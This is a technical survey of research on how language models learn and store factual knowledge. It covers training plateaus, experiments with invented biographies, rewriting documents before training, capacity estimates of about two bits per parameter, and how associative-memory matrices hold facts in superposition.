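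This assumes exponential forgetting, in which the model loses the same fraction of its remaining memory in each equal interval. In the OLMo experiment, forgetting slowed down over time, so the exact numbers don't apply to a real model.

### The plateau before individual facts

The OLMo checkpoints had already been trained on at least 168 billion tokens. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model at the start of training learns no facts about individuals for a while. The researchers trained a small transformer, with 44 million parameters, only on biographies of invented people. By default there were 64,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program wrote a new biography every time a person came up, choosing from 20 sentence templates per attribute and shuffling the sentences.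 The researchers tested the model on five further templates that training had never paired with that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence.

At first the model learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are. If there are 100 equally common majors, a model that has learned only this gives each a probability of 0.01 and has a loss of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The model quickly reached the corresponding loss for all six attributes, then plateaued. It began to connect particular people with their attributes only after this plateau. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.

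The attention heads were changing even while the loss barely moved. To predict someone's major, the model has to move information from the name to where the major will appear. Until an attention head does this, backpropagation spreads the error over irrelevant words and little of it reaches the name, so the layers that process the name learn slowly.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model from scratch while forcing it to use another model's attention weights from some point in that model's training. The new model had no plateau when the weights came from after the other model's plateau. It learned more slowly with weights from very early in training than with those of an untrained model. The early weights put more attention on words like "holds a degree in", which help predict the typical major but not a particular person's.

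Seeing some people more often than others shortened the plateau, presumably because a model can develop the necessary attention on a few familiar people and then use it for everyone. Zucchet and colleagues applied this by training a model first on a subset of the people and then on all 128,000. It got 94.9% of the attributes right. To test whether the first stage merely helped the model learn fewer people better, they trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. That model got nearly all of their attributes right, but this was only 63.3% of the attributes for all 128,000 people.

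As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident errors about people it had never seen. The best prediction for an unseen person is still a probability of 0.01 for each of the 100 majors, which gives a loss of 4.6, the same as for a model that has learned nothing about individuals. If the model instead gives one wrong major a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly, the right major gets about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. Zucchet and colleagues found that the loss on 16,000 people they had held back from training rose above the no-knowledge level shortly after the plateau ended.

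They don't establish which known people these guesses come from. Names may partly determine this, because the program built them all from the same lists of first, middle and last names, so a stranger shares parts of a name with many people in the training text. The model was at least less confident about strangers than about people in that text.

These models were trained solely on biographies, and the largest had about 400 million parameters. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that learning also plateaus on real training text, which covers many kinds of facts at once. Any plateaus there could overlap and be hard to see.

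### Text that a model memorises but cannot use

Zucchet and colleagues adapted their biographies from an earlier experiment, which shows that a model can recite a fact but fail to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model on the biographies alone, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

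In the basic version each person had a single biography, and the sentences always came in the same order. The model memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half, and most of its correct answers were about birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

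Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4 |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6 |

The facts, the model and the questions were the same throughout. Allen-Zhu and Li also found a remedy that doesn't require changing the biographies. They mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for later. With only one biography per person, the model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

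To find out what the varied wording changes, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict facts such as a person's employer from the model's last layer of hidden states at several positions in a biography. With one biography per person, accuracy for employers stayed at about 2% until the position just before the company's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The hidden state at the name "Anya Briar Forger" therefore contained almost no information about her employer, Meta. The model needed the rest of the text, and had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, therefore works for Meta". A question that gives only her name doesn't include the birth date or university the model relied on.

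With five shuffled wordings, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the first of them appeared. Because shuffling sometimes puts the employer first, the name is the only cue the model can always rely on. In another test, the researchers gave the model only the name. A probe's accuracy in predicting each attribute then closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy in answering questions about it.

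A model can learn to answer questions about people who have only one biography in its training text if other people have several. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the training text and used only celebrities in the fine-tuning questions. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. When another language model wrote more natural biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not help. The model seems to learn from the celebrities to associate facts with names, and to do the same for other people whose biographies are similar.

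They also trained a model to fill in blanks, as BERT does. Even when trained on varied biographies, it could answer questions only about attributes made of single or independent words, such as a major or a date. For a birthplace like Bellevue, WA, it could predict the city from the state and the state from the city without connecting either to the person. This may have made BERT look less knowledgeable in tests like LAMA, though LAMA's single-token answers reduce the problem.

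Text can be unusable for another reason. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries. They trained one copy on 1,000 capitals in plain statements of the form "The capital of X is Y", where the country's name is practically the only cue. They trained the other on the same capitals in five forms, including questions and dialogues. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as plain statements.

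Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen in this training, the first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%. The first copy still scored zero after training four times as long on the new facts.

The first copy had stored the capitals with the countries. When Jang and colleagues took the hidden state just before the answer in the statement form and inserted it at the same place in the list form, the score rose from 0 to 96.3%. The second copy had learned beforehand a way of responding to such prompts, which didn't depend on true facts. When its early training paired countries with the wrong capitals, it still answered 63.9% of the later list prompts correctly.

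Jang and colleagues' result probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary models. Pythia's earlier training must have included many lists from the web, so the experiment's thousands of near-identical sentences may have temporarily narrowed what it could do. A little variety helped a lot. When 5% of the early training used other forms, the score on the list form was already 38%. Large models train on far more varied text than this, which would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that phrasing barely affects newer models.

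Repetition alone is not enough in larger models either. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained repeatedly on one statement could recite the new fact but not use it flexibly. Training for eight times as many steps did not improve its answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Training on 24 different prompts about the fact worked much better.

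### Rewriting documents before training

Developers can't find five existing descriptions of every obscure fact, but they can have a language model write new ones. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tried this with real documents in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They took 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the corresponding articles. In their method, a model first reads an article and proposes ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline or linking them to related facts. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the results become training text.

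They compared this with simpler kinds of rewriting, generating about 4 billion words for each:

| Training text | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 |

The original model scored 65.9% with the right article in its prompt, so Active Reading worked about as well as letting the model look up the answer. The highest-scoring version was told that a trivia test was coming, but a version without this information still scored 63.3%.

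Active Reading taught the model more than generated questions and answers did, even though the questions and answers covered the most test answers in a sample of 100 questions that Lin and colleagues checked. Answer coverage therefore does not explain Active Reading's advantage. The text also did not need to come from a more knowledgeable model, since text from a 70-billion-parameter model produced a slightly lower score, 62.3%. Lin and colleagues think the reason is variety, because texts that Active Reading produced from the same article shared fewer phrases than paraphrases did. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the biography experiments.

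The method requires more than a million generated words per test question. Giving the model sixteen times as many other Wikipedia articles to learn substantially lowered its score. The wrong answers remained plausible. For example, when asked who received a certain award in 2010, the model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. A higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary training text restored the score, though Lin and colleagues can't fully explain why the ordinary text helps. They then rewrote all 6 million Wikipedia articles into 1 trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA, up from 7.3% and above the 17.1% of a Llama model fifty times its size.

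In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested rewording a document separately from presenting its content in a different way. They collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the OLMo 2 models' training data. They trained some models on the originals repeatedly, some on paraphrases as well, and some on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that another model had generated from the documents. The number of tokens was the same in each case.

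In the version closest to real pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts correctly before it had read anything about the documents. It reached 37.2% after reading the originals, 37.5% with paraphrases included, and 42.3% with only the blogs, textbooks and answers. These gains are small for 100 readings. The blogs, textbooks and answers contained the exact words of the correct answers less often than the originals did. However, a model that had read only those texts gave the exact wording of the original facts a lower probability than one that had read the originals.

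Lee and colleagues also suggest that batch size explains why paraphrases helped Allen-Zhu and Li's model so much and Chang and colleagues' so little. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048. In small batches, a model begins to overfit after about 20 readings of the same document, and paraphrases delay this. The additional unrelated text in large batches has a similar effect, so paraphrases add little. But the two experiments measured different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed at answering questions, which Chang and colleagues never tested.

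*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes how developers applied the lesson in production. They first looked for web pages that would have helped with questions their model had failed. More than 60% of these pages were missing from the training text, so rewriting could not have been the whole solution. They also compared ways of training on the encyclopedia pages they did have, including rewriting them. One rewrite turned a sentence about the founding of Saint Petersburg into a guide's remarks on a riverboat. Repeating the original pages gave a score of 59.5% on a test of Wikipedia facts. Training on rewrites alone raised the score by 2.3 points, and mixing repeated pages, rewrites and generated questions raised it by 6.9.

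Several methods that had worked in small experiments no longer helped significantly when the developers combined them or applied them at a larger scale. Models trained for longer on a much larger collection of text sometimes scored lower on factual tests than those from short runs. The developers attribute this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training text, and repeating the text more times did not solve the problem. They extended the rewriting to about 30% of their factual web documents, which raised the score on one factual test by about 3 points in a short run.

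## How many facts the parameters can hold

A model has a fixed number of parameters, each stored in a fixed number of bits, so it can hold only a limited number of facts, however well training works. Researchers have looked for this limit by training models on data whose information content they know exactly.

### Counting facts in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among $K$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so a major drawn from a list of 100 takes 6.6 bits and a birth date drawn from 67,200 takes 16.0. The size of a fact therefore depends on how many answers were possible, not on the answer's length.

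In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li used this measure on invented biographies like those in their earlier work. A program drew the attributes at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate the bits of information in each biography. Birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and pronoun come to 47.6 bits per person. The city where someone works adds no bits, because the employer determines it.

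The model also has to learn which names exist. The program could produce 160 million names, so picking out the 100,000 in a particular dataset takes $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000/100{,}000) \approx 10.6$ bits per name. In total, a dataset of 100,000 people contains about 5.8 million bits.

A model can know part of a fact. If it gives the right major a probability of 0.5, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored 5.6 of the 6.6 bits. If it gives each of the 100 majors a probability of 0.01, it has stored none. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

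$$R = \frac{N\,(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N\,(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{value}})}{P}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and the two $\ell$ terms are the model's average losses per person, in bits. Only the names and attributes count. Words such as "spent her early years in" do not. Allen-Zhu and Li proved, for a closely related kind of dataset, that parameters holding fewer bits than this could not reach such low losses on average.

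### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. A program wrote a new biography of a person each time that person appeared in training. After 1,000 exposures to each person, models of every size could store at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the facts amounted to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 3 million parameters are enough for the facts about 100,000 people.

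At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They put those sources at 20.5 billion words, so their estimate assumes an average of less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they believe but did not measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports a far less favourable estimate from 2024, in which Lu and colleagues calculated that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

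The figure of 2 bits also depends on heavy repetition. When each fact appeared 100 times during training instead of 1,000, the models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. The capital of the United States may appear a thousand times, but most facts about most people appear far less often.

Capacity in this sense includes facts that the model has stored but cannot use. It was still close to 2 bits per parameter when each person had only one fixed biography, even though a model trained that way can hardly answer questions about the facts. With varied biographies, fine-tuned models could answer questions about nearly everything they had stored. Capacity fell only slightly when a Llama model wrote 40 versions of each biography, and the drop was probably due to irrelevant details in those versions.

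The network's design mattered less than one might expect. With 1,000 exposures, even models without MLP layers reached about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. But with 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

Developers often shrink a trained model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. In Allen-Zhu and Li's models, reducing the parameters from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on the stored facts, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A heavily compressed copy may therefore lack facts that the original model had. The researchers used only one compression method, and they suggest that training a model to work with 4-bit numbers might avoid much of the loss.

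### Extra computation does not add room

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several MLP blocks but uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 blocks per layer, which used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Its capacity divided by its total number of parameters was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. Parameters can evidently store facts even if the model uses those parameters for few tokens.

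A looped model does the opposite and reuses its parameters, passing the hidden states through one stack of layers several times before it produces a token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models with four passes and ordinary models of the same size on invented biographies. The models had between 1 million and 40 million parameters, and each person appeared 1,000 times in the training data. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

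Looping did help with tasks that combine pieces of knowledge. One task was to work out an arithmetic expression modulo 23 without writing steps. On the longest expressions, an ordinary two-layer model got 7.5% right, and a model that used its two layers six times got 78.0%. An ordinary model with twelve separate layers, and therefore far more parameters, got 34.8%. So a small model can be good at reasoning even though it has little room for facts.

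### Why random strings give a higher figure

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-type models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a string 704. There are no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict these tokens better than chance if it has memorised them. The number of bits memorised is the total in the data minus the bits of uncertainty that remain:

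$$\text{memorised} = n \times 64 \times 11 - \text{total loss in bits}$$

for $n$ strings. As the researchers added more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. It levelled off at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters, which is enough for some 36,000 strings. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

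Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures something different from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits, although Morris and colleagues call theirs a slightly larger estimate. They trained models on random strings, where every token counts and the model only has to continue text it has seen. Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies, where most tokens are ordinary English that doesn't count, although the model uses some of its parameters to predict it. The model also has to connect each attribute with a name and produce it after any of 50 wordings. The 3.6-bit figure estimates how much information of any kind a parameter can hold, while the 2-bit figure estimates how much factual information it held after the model trained only on short biographies.

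Both figures could be too low, since training may not find the best use of the parameters. But a real model probably stores less than 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, because it has much more to learn than facts.

### Competition for room

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth the size of the text. Text can be compressed, but not nearly enough to fit in the model.

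The training loss influences what gets the space. Suppose that some piece of knowledge takes $b$ bits to store, saves $s$ bits of loss each time it is relevant, and is relevant $f$ times per billion tokens. The saving for each bit of storage is then

$$\frac{f\,s}{b}$$

For an isolated fact with $K$ equally likely answers, $b$ and $s$ are both $\log_2 K$, so each stored bit saves $f$ bits. A fact that comes up 100 times per billion tokens therefore saves 100 bits for each bit stored. A grammar rule that takes 1,000 bits to store but saves one bit in every twenty tokens saves 50 million bits over the same billion tokens, or 50,000 for each bit stored. A model that made the best use of limited room would store such rules and the frequent facts first, and leave out every fact below some frequency.

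Real training doesn't sort facts so neatly, and facts that follow a pattern take less room than isolated ones. But the example shows why a model may not store a rare fact, even if it could easily hold that fact on its own. A larger model would store rarer facts but would still have a cut-off.

Morris and colleagues saw something like this competition on real text. As the training set grew, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. After that, they memorised less about particular passages and got better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that once a model can no longer store each passage separately, it has to share information between passages.

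Allen-Zhu and Li tested how other training data affects a model's capacity to store useful facts. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, and the rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared at most once. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, capacity for the useful facts was as much as 20 times lower than without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than models trained without junk had reached after 100.

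Competition from other text can prevent a model from learning a fact even when its parameters still have room for it. The models learned almost nothing from the junk, so it did not fill up their parameters. The longer gaps between useful biographies do not explain the loss either. When the researchers replaced the junk with endless repetitions of biographies of 1,000 people, the gaps were just as long, but capacity for the useful facts did not fall. A likely reason for the difference is that a model soon learns the repeated biographies, which then hardly change its parameters, whereas unpredictable text keeps changing them.

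Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold. When models saw each useful biography 300 times, the token eliminated the loss relative to models that saw each one 100 times without junk data. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org. The training data didn't explain that the token marked useful text, but the models could learn that facts after it tended to recur.

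### Rare facts and small models

If frequency and size both matter, models should do best on common facts, and larger models should know more of the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues had found evidence of both by 2023. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports that they showed accuracy on a question to be closely related to the number of training documents that mention the person or thing it is about. Li adds that in the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of model size.

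Smith and colleagues combined the two in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and the models produced 8,913. An automated service checked the references against public catalogues, and another model judged whether they were relevant. The researchers could not see the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for its frequency. For 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they fitted

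$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change, with 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A topic with ten times as many works gains about as much as it would from doubling the size of the model.

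The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone explains 42%, and frequency adds 18 percentage points. Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with the idea that stored facts interfere with one another, but they acknowledge that the data do not favor this explanation over others.

The test itself may produce part of the frequency effect. A model asked to name ten works on a topic with only 32 has few right answers available, however well it knows them. The citation counts are less affected by this problem. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model had apparently learned about less famous papers. One author co-founded the checking service, but the others tested it against human reviewers, and it never marked an invented reference as real.

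Li used a test of factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. The test had 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as founding years and the research fields of computer scientists. After removing ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use at one time, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment would suggest.

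A model's capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters, while these test scores grow only with the logarithm of that number. The two are consistent because there are many more obscure facts than famous ones. Each further level of obscurity therefore takes far more capacity to store, but the test gives every level the same weight.

The close fit is partly due to how Li built the test. Li used six models of increasing size to define the levels, and assigned a question to a level if that level's model answered it and the next smaller one did not. Li also discarded questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection favours questions on which size helps. Li refitted the line 93 times, leaving out one model each time, and the fit barely changed, but this doesn't correct for how the questions were selected. SimpleQA provides better support because its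 questions were not selected this way. Size also explained 90% of the variation in SimpleQA scores, although for only ten models.

Li also has to assume that models had similar training and that they answer when they know the answer, and both assumptions sometimes fail. The method puts Nemotron-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, at about 490 billion. It puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 890 billion and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion, but Li attributes the lower estimate to more frequent refusals, which count as wrong answers. Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers after outside researchers showed that the estimates depended heavily on it. The 90% prediction interval still runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

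Among models of the same size, newer ones did not score detectably higher on Li's questions, but they gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Li concludes that factual knowledge cannot be compressed into fewer parameters the way skills can. However, the trend doesn't show that existing models have reached their capacity. Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewritten articles and raised its SimpleQA score above that of a model fifty times its size, so the smaller model must have had unused capacity.

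Results on Li's questions also show that accuracy depends on how often the particular fact appears. For the best-known institutions and places in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge, for example, appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened.

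### Facts seen but stored inexactly

A model that runs short of room can store many facts imprecisely, rather than drop some entirely and keep the others intact. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) calculated how many errors this must cause.

In one thought experiment, there are $N$ possible questions, each with one of $K$ equally likely answers. The answers to different questions are independent. A learner sees the answers to $M$ of the questions and keeps $B$ bits of information about them. It must then answer a question chosen at random from all $N$.

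For a question it has never seen, the learner can only guess, so it is wrong with probability $1 - 1/K$. For a question it has seen, the outcome depends on the size of its memory. With $K = 10$ possible answers and $B = 160$ bits of memory, each answer needs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so there is room for 48 exact answers. If the learner has seen 96 questions, there are $10^{96}$ possible lists of answers, but the memory has only about $10^{48}$ states. Many lists must therefore share the same state, and the learner can't give the right answers for all of them.

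To find the lowest possible error rate, we can count how many lists one state can serve if the learner may get a fraction $D$ of the answers wrong. The errors can fall in about $2^{M h(D)}$ different sets of places, where

$$h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$$

and each of the $DM$ errors can hide any of $K-1$ true answers. One state therefore serves about $2^{M h(D)}(K-1)^{DM}$ lists. All $2^B$ states together must cover $K^M$ lists. Taking logarithms and dividing by $M$ gives

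$$\frac{B}{M} \;\ge\; \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

With 96 facts, $B/M$ is 1.67 bits, so the smallest possible $D$ is about 0.26. Even with the best possible storage method, the learner will incorrectly recall at least 26% of the answers it has seen.

Keeping 48 answers exactly and guessing the other 48 would be worse, with 45% wrong on average. To minimize errors, a learner should therefore spread its memory over all the facts, even though this makes each one somewhat unreliable. But a learner that kept 48 exact answers could decline to answer the rest, if it also stored a record of which ones it had kept.

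If $\delta$ stands for the smallest possible $D$, and $c = M/N$ for the share of questions whose answers the learner has seen, the bound for all the questions together is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; c\,\delta + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The first term comes from facts the learner saw but stored inexactly, and the second from facts it never saw. Wang and colleagues worked out the values for 5,000 questions, ten answers and 160 bits:

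| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Seen facts wrong (%) | All questions wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.4 | 0 | 89.6 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 89.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5 | 88.8 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3 | 87.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1 | 83.1 |

A learner that sees more facts scores slightly higher overall but recalls each fact it has seen much less reliably. The overall accuracy score alone would not show this drop in recall.

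The bound is generous to the learner because it leaves out the memory needed to record which questions have stored answers. Listing 50 questions out of 5,000 would take about 400 bits, more than the entire memory. But the bound is too strict for real knowledge, where one fact often helps predict another. It also assumes that all facts are equally common and that the learner always answers.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models. They made up names, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3-8B on the pairs. They left the model's own parameters unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. The error rates on pairs from the training data, in per cent, were:

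| Pairs | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

Errors rose with the number of pairs and fell with the rank, as the theory predicts. But Wang and colleagues stress that rank is only a proxy for memory, and the adapters were probably not full. The digits for all 28,672 pairs come to about 95,000 bits. Even the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold more than sixty times as much. The model saw each pair only 20 times, far fewer than the 100 or 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so insufficient training may explain many of the errors. The experiment does show that a model can get facts wrong even after seeing them in training, and that this happens more often when it has more facts to learn.

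Two further tests fit the idea of inexact storage. In the first, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 512 pairs made errors on 3.5% of direct questions and 15.2% of paraphrased ones, although paraphrasing might also make a perfectly stored fact harder to retrieve. In the second, each group of about ten questions depended on a single fact. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when the answers were independent.

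The references that Smith and colleagues collected suggest that something similar happens with real facts. Models of all sizes sometimes named a real paper but got its year, journal or one of its authors wrong. The checking service fully verified 72% of the references from the largest Llama model and could not verify 13%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30% and 42%. The remaining 15% and 28% fell in between, and many of these references combined correct details with false ones.

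## How a fact is represented in the weights

A neural network can store thousands of facts in one matrix, with each fact slightly changing every number in it, whereas a database stores each fact in a separate place. Researchers described the simplest form of this shared storage, the linear associative memory, in the early 1970s. It shows how a model could store a fact and then lose it while learning others.

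### Many facts in one matrix

Suppose that all the facts concern one relation and that no two subjects share an answer. Each subject and each answer has a vector of $d$ numbers with length 1. Fact $i$ links the subject vector $e_i$ to the answer vector $u_i$, and the memory is the matrix

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i e_i^\top$$

Each term is a $d \times d$ table that contains every product of a number in $u_i$ and a number in $e_i$. To look up subject $k$, we multiply the matrix by its vector:

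$$W e_k = u_k + \sum_{i \neq k} (e_i \cdot e_k)\, u_i$$

The dot product $e_i \cdot e_k$ measures how much two vectors overlap. It is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. The result is the right answer plus a little of every other answer, and the amount of each depends on how much its subject overlaps with the one we asked about.

If all the subject vectors were at right angles to one another, there would be no such noise. But a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 such vectors, so a matrix with a million numbers would hold only 1,000 facts. Random vectors are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.03 here. Using them lets the matrix hold far more facts than it has dimensions, but adds some noise. Researchers call this sharing of dimensions superposition.

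To read out an answer, we take the dot product of $We_k$ with every answer vector and pick the highest score. The right answer scores about 1. A competitor scores something by chance, because its vector overlaps slightly with the right answer's, its own subject overlaps slightly with the one we asked about, and every other fact adds a product of two small overlaps. The typical size of this noise is

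$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d} + \frac{N}{d^2}}$$

The highest of thousands of competitors scores about four times as much. For $d = 1{,}000$:

| Facts stored | Typical noise | Best competitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.4 |

With 10,000 facts, the matrix returns the right answer practically every time. With 50,000 it does so about half the time, and with 100,000 it usually returns a wrong answer. Adding facts makes all of them less reliable, including those it used to return correctly. The wrong answers all belong to other subjects, since the matrix can return only answers it has stored.

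Facts about similar subjects interfere with each other more. If two subject vectors overlap by 0.5 instead of 0.03, looking up one subject gives the other's answer a score of 0.5 before any noise.

Training can produce such a matrix without anyone designing it. If a model scores each answer $v$ as $u_v \cdot We$, then one training step on a sentence with subject vector $e$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_v (y_v - p(v))\, u_v e^\top$$

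where $y_v$ is again 1 for the answer in the text and 0 for the others. The step adds the right answer's table and subtracts a little of the tables for the wrong answers.

If we ignore the subtraction, a fact that appears $c$ times has $c$ copies in the sum. Among 100,000 facts that appear once each, a fact that appears five times scores 5, and its best competitor scores only about 1.6. But the extra copies also add noise to every other lookup. If 1,000 of the 100,000 facts had a hundred copies each, the typical noise would rise above 3, and the facts with one copy could no longer be retrieved. Real training is less extreme, because the step shrinks as $p(v)$ for the right answer approaches 1, so more repetitions of a fact the model already predicts well add little.

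### What a transformer can store this way

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that associative memories use their parameters almost as efficiently as possible. A $d \times d$ matrix can hold a number of facts proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, if each fact has its own answer. An MLP with $m$ hidden units can hold a number proportional to $md$. When they trained both kinds of memory, the largest set of facts each could learn with 99% accuracy grew at the predicted rate.

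They then studied a one-layer transformer whose input sequences each contained one subject token and one relation token among filler tokens. They proved that the transformer can answer every question if the number of either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters is roughly proportional to the number of facts.

In the proof for attention alone, the heads pick out "France" and "capital" and ignore the filler. A matrix then turns "France" into the sum of all answers about France, such as Paris and the French president, and turns "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Paris gets the highest total because it is the only answer in both sums. In the MLP version, the heads add the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP maps that sum to Paris.

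When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on this task, the models could make up for fewer MLP parameters with more attention parameters, as long as they had enough attention to find the right tokens. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLP layers can still store facts. So there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to store all its facts in its MLP layers.

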